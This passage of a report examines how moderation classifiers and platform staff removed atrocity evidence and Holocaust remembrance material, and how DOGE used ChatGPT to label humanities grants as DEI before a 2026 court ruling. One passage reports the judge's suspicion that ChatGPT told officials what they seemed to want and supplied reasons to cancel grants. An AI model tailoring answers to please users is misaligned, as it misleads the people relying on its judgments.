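Media-bias detectors also separate wording from truth. The Media Bias Project's *Annotation Manual Expert Dataset* tells annotators that exposing factual errors is not the aim, and has them label each sentence as biased or not, and separately as factual or opinionated. Under the manual, a word is not biased merely because its topic is controversial, so "abortion" is acceptable but "abortionist" is biased. The same rule should protect "massacre" where it simply names what happened.

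However, the manual also treats one-sided terms and strongly opinionated adjectives as signs of bias, and offers neutral alternatives where possible. Nothing important is lost when "coronavirus" replaces "Wuhan virus", but replacing "massacre" with "incident" hides that people were murdered. The manual's advice on verbs is more helpful to witnesses, because it treats "say" as neutral and warns that "claim" makes readers more sceptical. "Survivors claimed" could therefore count as biased against the survivors.

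Fake-news detectors that rely on emotion are harder to defend than persuasion labels, whose designers can say they never accused anyone of lying. Labeling a survivor's account "fake" is such an accusation. Some developers use the emotions in a text as a clue that it is false, which can work if the false stories in their data are more emotional than the true ones. But grief and anger are normal in testimony about a massacre, and they don't make it less likely to be true. Wording can be a very poor substitute for checking the facts. The fake-news model in the previous section, for example, flagged 98% of replies correcting misinformation.

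## Platform removals of war footage and Holocaust remembrance

YouTube, Facebook and Instagram can delete a video based on a classifier's score, which can also contribute to closing the account that posted it, whereas a newspaper can ignore a "loaded language" label. Much of the deleted material directly documents atrocities, such as footage of bombed markets and of civilians shot while fleeing, so these cases are closer to the subject of this report than most of the evidence so far. But they reveal less about the classifiers, because platforms often don't say whether software, a moderator or a user's complaint caused a removal.

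### YouTube and Syria, 2017

Facebook was removing war footage in response to user complaints before classifiers handled most removals. In January 2014, the Syrian activist Abdulsalam photographed the dead after a barrel bomb hit a bakery in the town of al-Bab, and posted the pictures on Facebook. Facebook deleted them seven months later because other users had complained about the gore. His own copies had burned by then. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) describes his case and reports that Facebook also removed pictures of violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar that year after users flagged them.

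In June 2017, YouTube introduced machine learning to find extremist videos. Kayyali and Althaibani write in *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* that the human rights group Witness began hearing from its partners in July about missing Syrian footage, and that thousands of videos were disappearing by August. The Intercept reported that YouTube shut down 900 groups and individuals documenting the war. One was the Idlib Media Center, whose manager said it had lost three years of documentation "in a moment".

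In CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017), YouTube admitted that "sometimes we make the wrong call". Eliot Higgins's investigative group, Bellingcat, also lost videos. Higgins got them back and blamed an imperfect system, not malice.

It is harder to tell whether the software or the reviewers were responsible for the mistakes. YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online* describes software that flags videos for human review. If YouTube followed that procedure, a person approved each mistaken removal, though the classifier determined which videos the reviewers saw. Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, wrote in December 2017 that the software had flagged 98% of the videos removed for violent extremism, and that reviewers were removing nearly five times as many as before. A reviewer who knows little about Syria could easily accept the software's flag on a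 bombing video that appears in a queue of suspected propaganda.

### How software recognises a video

Platforms train image and video classifiers much as they train text classifiers. TIME's *These Tech Companies Managed to Eradicate ISIS Content* reports that Facebook and YouTube trained models to identify beheadings and propaganda videos, using material their moderators had flagged as extremist. A video model usually scores single frames or short clips and combines the scores. If it keeps only the highest score, a ten-minute interview with a survivor that includes three seconds of dead bodies can score as high as a clip that shows only dead bodies.

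Mistakes by moderators could also end up in the training data. In late 2019, Facebook's software and some of its users flagged Eye on Alhasakah, a Syrian citizen journalist's page with 50,000 followers. A moderator then banned the page for praising violence. Facebook restored it about 12 weeks later, after TIME asked about it, and said the moderator had been wrong. Dia Kayyali of Witness worried that during the ban the page had been used as a training example of extremism, which would teach the classifier to flag similar pages. Facebook and YouTube deny that this can happen, but they keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check.

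The matching software mentioned in the first section converts each file into a hash, a string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one pixel produces a completely different exact hash, while a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same after small changes. One simple version shrinks a frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than the frame's average and 0 for the rest. The software compares two frames by counting how many of the 64 digits differ.

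Suppose the software accepts up to ten differing digits as a match. A copy of a banned execution video that differs in three digits after compression will match, and so will a news agency's copy that differs in six because of a logo in the corner. The caption and the uploader's identity don't affect the count.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* describes a database of hashes shared by companies including Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2020 it held more than 300,000 hashes of "terrorist" content. The report says that any edit to a video, even shortening it, prevents the filter from catching it. If so, the filter affects archives most, because they have to keep originals intact for courts, while propagandists can trim a few seconds to avoid a match. Meta's own matching is looser. According to *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), a decision by the Oversight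 Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation, Meta automatically removes files "identical or near identical" to ones its teams have banned.

### Why propaganda and evidence can look the same

Killers often film their own crimes. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli. According to Human Rights Watch, the warrant was based largely on seven videos of killings, some posted by the unit he commanded. The video a unit posts can be identical to the copy a prosecutor uses as evidence.

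Footage can also be evidence of a crime other than the one its makers wanted to show. Chris Woods, founder of the monitoring group Airwars, told Human Rights Watch that the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria once asked his group for a deleted Islamic State video that showed civilians harmed by a coalition strike. Airwars had saved a copy.

A YouTube official told The Intercept that a clip can be news when a journalist posts it and "glorification of violence" when somebody else does. Facebook's moderators could likewise leave one of two identical videos online and remove the other, according to TIME. To do that consistently, they need the caption, the account's history and some knowledge of the war. A model that sees only the video can't tell the two copies apart, as with the commander's order posted without commentary.

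### Counting the missing evidence

In April 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in its reports and found that 619 of 5,396 no longer worked. It also published figures from Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that archives footage from Syria and Yemen.

| Collection | Items | No longer online | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
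| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

Some of the evidence in these counts may be missing because the people who posted it took it down. A Syrian activist might delete a channel to protect relatives, for example. Human Rights Watch's press release, *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020), says that the 619 items "had been removed", but the full report says that platforms had presumably removed them, or that users had deleted them or made them private. Error messages such as "Video unavailable" didn't show which had happened.

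Another of Mnemonic's figures is better evidence of mistakes by platforms, because it covers only content that a company agreed to put back. By 2020 the organisation had helped people get 650,357 items reinstated. The figure doesn't show how many of the removals began with a classifier.

Platforms relied more on automation in spring 2020, when the pandemic sent moderators home. On March 16, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review. The Syrian Archive runs a script every month to check whether the posts it has saved are still online. Taipei Times (2020) quotes the group as saying that YouTube's removal rate had "roughly doubled" since the beginning of the year, from 13% to 20%, though that is an increase of about half. The percentages are probably the share of archived posts that had gone offline to date, since TIME reported 16% earlier in 2020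 and Human Rights Watch reported 21% for June.

If so, the archive lost about seven percentage points in under six months, after losing 13 in all the years before. The timing suggests automation was responsible, but the count starts in January, more than two months before YouTube's announcement. It also can't distinguish removals by YouTube from removals by users.

### Footage from Ukraine

In April 2022, Facebook temporarily blocked hashtags that people were using to discuss and document the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, Meta explained that it automatically scans for violent content and takes it down. This is one of the few incidents that the company itself attributed to software.

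YouTube announced in March 2022 that it had removed more than 15,000 videos related to the war. This number covers every kind of violation, although people sometimes cite it as a measure of lost evidence. *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* says only that the videos broke YouTube's terms of service, so they could include Russian propaganda as well as footage of war crimes.

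Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, filmed at least 17 bodies and several burnt-out cars in a suburb of Kyiv where Russian troops had shot people trying to escape. Facebook and Instagram quickly took his videos down. As a test for BBC's *AI* (2023), reporters uploaded four of the videos to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three, then removed them ten minutes later. When the reporters tried again, the videos would not upload. They appealed on the grounds that the footage was evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed.

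The speed of the removals suggests that software made the first decisions, and matching against banned files would explain why the second upload failed, but neither company confirmed this. The test was hard for the platforms because a new account has no history to suggest that it belongs to a journalist. Four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, but the exemption for war footage in the public interest failed for three of the four on each platform. YouTube replied that it makes exceptions for such footage but is not an archive.

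### Lower thresholds after October 7, 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, people posted far more graphic material than usual. Meta responded by lowering the scores at which its classifiers removed posts in any language from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, the change applied to Meta's policies on graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta called the change temporary but had not reversed it by December 11.

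A lower threshold catches more posts that break the rules but also removes more that don't. Here are invented results for 10,000 posts from a war, of which 1,000 break the rules.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Allowed posts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 600 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 200 more violations and wrongly removes 200 more allowed posts. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches only 100 more violations and wrongly removes another 650 posts. At 0.50, half of all removals are mistakes. The second step causes more wrongful removals per violation caught because most of the easy violations already have high scores, and the model can't classify many of the remaining posts well.

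A war can increase wrongful removals even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose witnesses post five times as many allowed videos, and the classifier's error rate on them doesn't change. At a threshold of 0.80, wrongful removals rise from 250 to 1,250.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video posted to Instagram in November 2023. The video showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, and its caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. No person reviewed the video until the user took the case to the Board.

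Meta's rules banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting. When Meta's staff finally reviewed the video, they couldn't tell whether it showed any. They also concluded that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Meta restored the video.

The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. But the "high confidence" that led to the appeal's rejection suggests that the video might have been removed even at the old threshold. The appeal was also a poor safeguard, since Meta relied on classifiers to check a classifier's decision. The Board found that Meta's systems did not seem to be set up to add warning screens to graphic videos when the context condemned the violence, and that it was unclear whether they could send such videos for human review instead.

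Meta also used matching software to remove copies of videos that its staff had banned. As a precaution, it withheld the strikes, or penalty points, that normally follow such removals and can lead to a suspended account. The Board welcomed this but thought it insufficient. It also objected that Meta stopped recommending the restored hospital video to adults, which limited the video's audience even though viewers already had to click through a warning.

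The Board decided a second case at the same time, about a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her during the October 7 attack. Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) describes the caption as urging people to share the video so that everyone could "witness the tragedy". Meta removed it under its policy on dangerous organisations. The rule was at fault in this case because it initially banned third-party footage of identifiable victims at the moment of attack, whatever the purpose. The Board considered that a reasonable starting point, because it protected the hostages' safety and dignity, but thought Meta should have changed it sooner. Meta began to allow such footage from accounts on a special list around October 20, and from everyone else on November 16.

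### Photographs and speeches from the Nazi period

Platforms have also removed images that historians use, even though these are more than 80 years old and often famous, so there is less doubt about what they show.

In August 2018, the Anne Frank Center for Mutual Respect, an American organisation, posted an article on the need for Holocaust education with a photograph of starving, naked children in Auschwitz. Spiro (2018) reports in *Facebook pulls Auschwitz photo for nudity* that Facebook deleted the post and restored it about six hours after the center complained on Twitter. Facebook said it doesn't allow nude images of children but recognised the photograph's historical importance. Fox News' *Facebook deletes post of naked Holocaust victims* attributes the deletion to algorithms, but Facebook didn't specify in its apology who or what made the decision. The photograph did contain nudity,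 but it was a mistake to delete it for that reason.

A month earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the company should not take down Holocaust denial. Facebook therefore removed a photograph of Holocaust victims at a time when its rules allowed posts denying the Holocaust. It banned such posts in October 2020.

YouTube banned Holocaust denial in June 2019, along with videos that promote Nazi ideology. Scott Allsop, a British history teacher in Romania, immediately lost a channel of revision aids built up over 15 years. It included footage of Hitler speaking after he became chancellor and of Goebbels discussing propaganda. *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'* (Roberts) reports that Allsop assumed an algorithm had found the videos. He appealed and YouTube restored the channel. He knew of two other history teachers whose channels had been suspended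 on the same day.

YouTube said that a person had reviewed every video removed in the sweep, according to a Washington Post story carried by NDTV. The removed videos included an interview with the British Holocaust denier David Irving, which the Southern Poverty Law Center, a group that campaigns against hate, had published to explain what was wrong with his views. If YouTube's statement is true, human reviewers also mistook teaching for propaganda. They may have been working quickly. CJR's *What YouTube doesn’t say when it announces the removal of offensive videos* (2019) reports that YouTube removed more than 100,000 videos for hate speech between April and June, five times as many as in the previous three months.

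A day after Facebook announced a ban on Holocaust denial, it removed an old post by Izabella Tabarovsky, a Jewish journalist. The post promoted her article about the Jews killed outside the camps, including her own relatives at Babyn Yar in Kyiv. The article's headline began "Most Jews Weren't Murdered In Death Camps", which software or a hurried moderator might have mistaken for denial. Tabarovsky never found out which of the two was responsible. Facebook restored the post more than six months later, after the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked about it, according to the agency's story in Israel National News.

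The same article describes how Facebook repeatedly rejected advertisements from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, including one with a 1930s picture of children wearing the yellow star. By the time an appeal succeeded, the news event that had prompted the advertisement had often passed. Facebook also shut the account of the Norwegian Center for Holocaust and Minority Studies for five days, along with the accounts of 12 employees. A local spokesperson could not say whether the error was technical or human.

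Facebook disabled the account of the IPN, Poland's state institute for historical remembrance, over a post about German crimes against Polish children. The post discussed a 1940 memorandum by Heinrich Himmler, so the institute had to describe a perpetrator's ideas to explain the crime. The institute attributes the decision to Facebook's "administrators".

### The Auschwitz Museum's posts

On April 12, 2024, the Auschwitz Museum announced that Facebook had flagged 21 of its posts at once. Each was a tribute to victims of the camp, with a photograph and some biographical details. The notices said that Facebook had moved the posts lower in people's feeds for breaking its rules. The Telegraph's *Facebook wrongly labels photographs of Auschwitz victims as showing ‘bullying’ and ‘nudity’* (2024) gives some of the labels:

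- Ida Mullerová, a Czech Jewish woman who died in the camp: sexual solicitation.
- Marie Sachnowitz, a Norwegian Jewish woman murdered in a gas chamber: adult nudity and sexual activity.
- Berek Anataba, a Polish Jewish man who died in the camp: bullying and harassment.

Other notices gave "hate speech" and "violence and incitement" as the reason, according to Notes from Poland (2024). Meta apologised and said that it had sent the notices by mistake, that the posts did not break its rules, and that it had never demoted them. The museum had reported that only some of the flagged posts were reinstated after it appealed, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's account. Outsiders can't see how Facebook ranks a post, so they can't check whether it demoted these.

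Facebook did delete one post, which commemorated Jewish children from an orphanage in Izieu, France. The museum said it had no way to appeal. Meta told The Telegraph that the deletion was a mistake and that it had restored the picture.

Many people blamed an algorithm. Notes from Poland reports that Meta did not say whether an automated system or a person had made the error. The OECD's *Facebook AI Moderation Wrongly Censors Auschwitz Memorial Posts* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats Meta's apology as confirmation that AI was responsible, but Meta didn't say that in the apology. A classifier is a plausible cause of the Izieu deletion but a less convincing explanation for the notices. A model that misread old portraits would probably make the same mistake repeatedly, whereas Facebook gave similar pictures several unrelated labels, all at once, after years without problems.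 This looks more like a fault in the software that sends notices.

Moderation also sometimes leaves Holocaust denial online. The Oversight Board examined a post denying the Holocaust that users had reported six times. Two reports reached human reviewers, who both found nothing wrong with the post. When one user appealed, an automated system closed the appeal under a policy introduced in 2020 to reduce the workload during the pandemic. That policy was still in force in May 2023.

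### The case for removing footage

The platforms have good reasons to remove some truthful footage. Islamic State used videos of executions to recruit people, and in 2019 a gunman broadcast his murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Someone who opens an app to see family photos has not agreed to watch either. Henrik Attorps, a Swedish prosecutor who used videos from YouTube to help convict a Syrian rebel of war crimes, told The Intercept that deletions worried him as a prosecutor but made him "a bit relieved" as a citizen.

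Footage can also harm the people in it. The Armenian video appears to show Azerbaijani soldiers capturing wounded Armenians, whose faces are visible. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from public curiosity, and Meta bans images that identify them, even if the person posting wants to expose abuse. Meta nevertheless left this video up behind a warning screen because it judged that the public interest outweighed the risk, and the Oversight Board agreed.

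For adults, a warning screen is usually better than removal because they can decide whether to look. But it protects viewers more than victims, because it does not hide a prisoner's face.

The exemptions often depend on somebody at the company noticing the post. Only specialist teams at Meta can apply the "newsworthiness allowance" that kept the Armenian video up. The post had fewer than 100 views, and no user had reported it. Meta's security team found it only because they had seen the same footage on Twitter. They then added the video to a matching system that was supposed to put a warning screen on every copy. Technical and human errors prevented this, and staff had to add the screen by hand about a month later.

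Classifiers can be set up to send some posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. After it wrongly removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms for nudity, Meta improved its detection of text and other clues that an image was about breast cancer. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that, over 30 days in 2023, this change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. A similar system could look for place names, dates and the names of human rights groups in captions on war footage. Propagandists could learn to add these details too, so the details would be better grounds for human review than for automatic approval.

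### Rules since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them instead. It kept automatic scanning for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and said it would require much higher confidence before removing a post. A higher threshold should spare some atrocity reports, for the reasons shown in the table above. But Facebook's software had classified Eye on Alhasakah as terrorism, which Meta continued to scan for. User reports can also lead to the removal of accurate material. Abdulsalam lost his photographs because users complained, and CJR's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019) describes supporters of the Syrian government filing false reports to get videos removed. Meta changed direction again with its 2026 plan for "AI-first enforcement".

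Some recent removals have nothing to do with classifiers. In October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups, including Al-Haq, because the US government had sanctioned them.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 8, 2025, gives journalists in the European Union some legal protection on the largest platforms. Media organisations can declare to a platform that they are editorially independent and subject to professional or legal standards. Before removing or restricting their content for breaking its terms of service, the platform must then give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. A platform that follows this rule can't delete a recognised broadcaster's war report within a minute, as Instagram did with the BBC's test uploads.

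The rule has exceptions, including for illegal content and for measures platforms take under EU law to protect children or reduce systemic risks. It also protects only people who provide media professionally, so a museum, a history teacher or a bystander with a phone would probably not qualify. Many of the removals described here affected users like these.

### Why complaints can't give an error rate

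Counting wrongful removals isn't enough to work out how often classifiers fail on atrocity reports. A false positive rate also requires a count of the harmless items that the classifiers left alone, which nobody complains about. To turn the 21 notices to the Auschwitz Museum into a rate, for instance, one would need to know how many similar posts Facebook checked and passed.

Even the number of mistakes is uncertain. Human Rights Watch gives these figures from Facebook for January to March 2020:

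| | Removed | Appealed | Restored on appeal | Restored without appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 |
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 |

Users appealed 1.9% of the removals for graphic violence, and Facebook restored a quarter of the items they appealed. If a quarter of all the removals were wrong, Facebook made more than 6 million mistakes, and if the only mistakes were the ones it corrected, it made 121,000. The true number is probably between the two, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the figures don't show where. For terrorist propaganda, Facebook restored about 90% of the reinstated items without any appeal, so a count based on successful appeals would have missed most of the mistakes that Facebook acknowledged.

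People who document wars often have difficulty contesting removals. Some have fled or died, and some never learn that a video is gone. Human Rights Watch notes that software can remove a video before anyone has seen it, which leaves investigators with no trace to follow. The mistakes that become public tend to involve people with connections. Facebook restored Eye on Alhasakah after TIME asked about it, and Tabarovsky's post after a news agency asked.

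In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong, and that it removed less than 1% of the content posted each day. Measured against all content instead of removals, the error rate would be less than 0.2%. Both rates cover everything from spam to nudity, and either could be far higher for footage of a massacre. To find out, someone would have to sample truthful atrocity reports, including those nobody complained about, and count how many the platform removes.

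## ChatGPT used to screen humanities grants on atrocities

In April 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump had set up to cut spending, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The grants were from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. DOGE had used ChatGPT to label grants as related to "DEI", including several on massacres and genocide. Platforms rarely disclose how they reach decisions, but a lawsuit in New York has made public the question DOGE asked ChatGPT, many of the answers and what officials did with them.

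DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and usually refers to policies for treating people fairly and bringing in groups that institutions used to exclude. ChatGPT was sorting the projects by subject, not checking them for toxicity or manipulation, and nobody accused them of being hateful or dishonest. A comment filter that flags "killed" is flagging a word it should ignore, but here the question was about the subject, so even a careful reader might have flagged a film about a massacre.

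### How answers became cancellations

On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. The NEH's own staff screened the grants first, rating every one awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (Judge Colleen McMahon, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

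Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on March 12. Neither had ever reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". By then he had also sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The Authors Guild (2026), one of the organisations that sued, points out that he did not search for "white" or "heterosexual". Such a list has the same weakness as the blocklist used on C4. A search for "native", another of Fox's words, would find both a history of massacres of Native Americans and a dictionary for native speakers of Greek.

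Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the agency's staff had marked "not applicable". For each of the 1,162 grant descriptions in his spreadsheet, he asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a short explanation. He pasted the explanations into his lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. If the staff had flagged a grant, Fox simply marked it as DEI, according to the list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies, another plaintiff (ACLS, 2026).

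Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Over the next two days DOGE sent most of the termination notices, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The version McMahon reproduces refers to the president's agenda but not to DEI or ChatGPT, so grantees could not tell from it that there was a label to contest.

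A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE's cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 were marked as DEI. Most of the other 420 or so seem to have been listed because the agency awarded them under Biden. Only about 40 grants from those years survived. More accurate answers from ChatGPT might therefore have changed the recorded reason for many cancellations without saving the grants.

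The DEI total appears to include grants that the agency's staff had flagged, so dividing 1,057 by 1,162 does not show that ChatGPT returned "Yes" 91% of the time.

### The reasons ChatGPT gave

McMahon quotes ChatGPT's recorded reasons for these three projects:

| Project | Reason for "Yes" |
| --- | --- |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873 | "The documentary explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights." |
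| *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | It "explores Jewish writers’ engagement with the Holocaust" and has "themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience". |
| *My Underground Mother*, a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust | It "addresses gender-based violence and overlooked histories" and amplifies "marginalized voices". |

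These summaries are reasonable. They contain no invented details or criticism of the projects, and they mostly identify the victims or describe them as overlooked. When lawyers asked Fox about the Colfax film, he agreed with ChatGPT because the film was "focused on a singular race". He defended the label on *My Underground Mother* because the film was about Jewish culture and women's voices.

A fourth grant supported research on China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The description covered surveillance, detention facilities and restrictions on language and religion. ChatGPT's answer was again "Yes". McMahon does not quote the reason given, but supposes it was the threat to a particular ethnic and religious group. She finds the decision especially odd because American administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had condemned the persecution.

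This kind of screening is especially likely to flag projects on genocide. In law, genocide means trying to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Victims are often killed because they belong to that group, so an accurate description has to name it. A screen that treats the mention of a minority as a sign of DEI will flag most such projects, however neutral the wording, unless applicants leave out the victims' identity.

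ChatGPT's reasons for classifying two veterans' grants differently suggest that ethnicity made the difference. One grant would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI because it aimed to recognise their contributions. The other offered war literature to veterans and serving troops and, in separate forums, to people in West Texas. ChatGPT labelled it "No" for DEI because the project "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

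### The prompt as a classifier

Fox's question served as a classifier. Making one this way takes only a spreadsheet and a sentence, with no annotators or training. That also makes it easy to skip defining the label and checking whether the model applies it correctly, which developers normally have to do.

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. When asked how he himself decided what concerned a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". Almost any work of history would fit that description, yet DOGE kept grants on Victorian poets and a German theologian.

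The words "at all" made the problem worse because they covered any connection, however faint, like a classifier threshold set just above zero. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, so "inclusive" may have acted as a trigger word. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, with an explanation that only restated the description and added "#DEI".

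The yes-or-no format then removed any difference of degree. A programme to recruit minority students and a film about a massacre would both get "Yes", and ChatGPT could not answer that a description was too short to tell. Putting the answer before the explanation may also have mattered. A language model writes its reply in order, so unless it works through the problem beforehand, an explanation after "Yes." can only justify a choice already made. Gligorić and colleagues got their best results when they instructed GPT-4 to reason step by step.

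Nobody measured how often the prompt gave wrong answers. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it. Testing mattered all the more because the agency's staff had already removed the obvious cases from the pool. Suppose that staff marked 1,000 grants "not applicable" and wrongly included 20 that really did fund DEI programmes. If ChatGPT catches 19 of these but also flags 30% of the other 980, it produces 19 correct flags and 294 false ones. Only about 6% of its flags are right. (These numbers are invented, and the true error rate is unknown.)

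Fox may not have used the same prompt for every grant. The prompt in ACLS's list is longer than the one McMahon quotes and tells ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". But the explanation for the plastics project began "This description", and the one for the war literature project began "This initiative". Either ChatGPT ignored the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. The plastics explanation also ran to about 170 characters, well over the limit.

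McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Language models sometimes give users the answers they seem to want. But the question was not openly slanted, and ChatGPT answered "No" for at least some grants. Someone could test this by giving ChatGPT the same grant descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral purpose, then counting how many answers changed.

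Even correct answers from ChatGPT would not have measured an application's merit. The table below applies several questions to an invented application for a film about the Orlath killings. The application's entire description is "A documentary about the murder of 140 Senni villagers, based on interviews with survivors."

| Question | Answer from the description |
| --- | --- |
| Does it relate at all to DEI? | Yes, if DEI includes the history of minorities |
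| Is a minority group central to the subject? | Yes |
| Would the money pay for recruiting or training people from particular groups? | Nothing suggests it |
| Is the research sound? | Impossible to tell |
| Is the film worth public money? | Impossible to tell |

DOGE used an answer to the first question to decide the last, whether a project should be funded. The NEH normally decides this by having experts read the full application, after which staff and an advisory council make recommendations. No model can replace that process by reading a description of a sentence or two.

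### Did ChatGPT get the answers wrong?

Whether ChatGPT labelled the atrocity grants correctly depends on what DEI means. If it covers any attempt to make an excluded group's history better known, "Yes" was a correct literal answer for the Colfax film. If it means programmes for recruitment, training or representation, "Yes" was wrong. Fox thought the label was right and McDonald thought it was wrong, as one would expect when a term has no agreed definition. Of the three kinds of fault set out in the first section, two were clearly present here, in the definition and in the use of the label. A fault in the model is harder to establish.

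Some other answers were wrong under any sensible definition. ChatGPT flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. Its rationale for the second was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. McMahon accepts that the grants on the Holocaust and on Native American boarding schools had some logical connection to themes the administration disliked, but she finds none in the Albany and Boston Pops cases.

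A better model would probably have let the concert recordings through. It might still have flagged the massacre, perhaps with a more persuasive explanation. To protect the atrocity grants, someone would have had to change the question or stop using the answer as grounds for cancellation. (Written policies, which give a model much fuller instructions, come up in the next section.)

The published answers can't show how common either kind of mistake was, because McMahon chose her examples to explain a legal decision. There seems to be no published count of how many grants concerned atrocities or how many of those ChatGPT flagged.

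### The ruling of May 7, 2026

McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE penalised grantees for views it associated with DEI, or for having received their grants under Biden. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that power to the agency's chairperson.

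The step from subject to viewpoint in the free-speech ground is open to argument, because a film about the Colfax Massacre, for example, need not take any position on diversity policy. McMahon answers that DOGE's perception is what counts. Officials who cancel a grant because they think it expresses a view they dislike are punishing that view, even if they have misread the project. For the same reason, she held that it "did not matter" whether the DEI label was correct.

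The equal-protection ground applies more directly to the atrocity grants. ChatGPT's explanations named the group involved, and Fox testified that he agreed with the explanations for that reason. The government normally needs a compelling reason to classify people by race or religion, and must do so as narrowly as possible. McMahon found that DOGE failed this test and would also have failed a much more lenient one. She noted that Congress had expressly told the agency to support work reflecting minority cultures.

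The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", and held that officials are responsible for an AI system's classifications when they adopt them. Fox's ignorance of how ChatGPT interpreted DEI was therefore no defence. The principle is useful for anyone harmed by an official's use of a classifier, but it doesn't apply to the removals by Meta and YouTube described earlier, because these constitutional limits bind the government and not private companies.

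### The government's case and the appeal

The government also argued, more seriously, that a dispute over cancelled grants is really about a contract and so belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the United States. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 gave this argument some support. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution, not their grant agreements, and that the Court of Federal Claims could not give them the remedy they wanted. She did not decide their separate claims under administrative law, because winning those too would have brought them no further remedy. She therefore did not have to settle how the two orders affected those claims.

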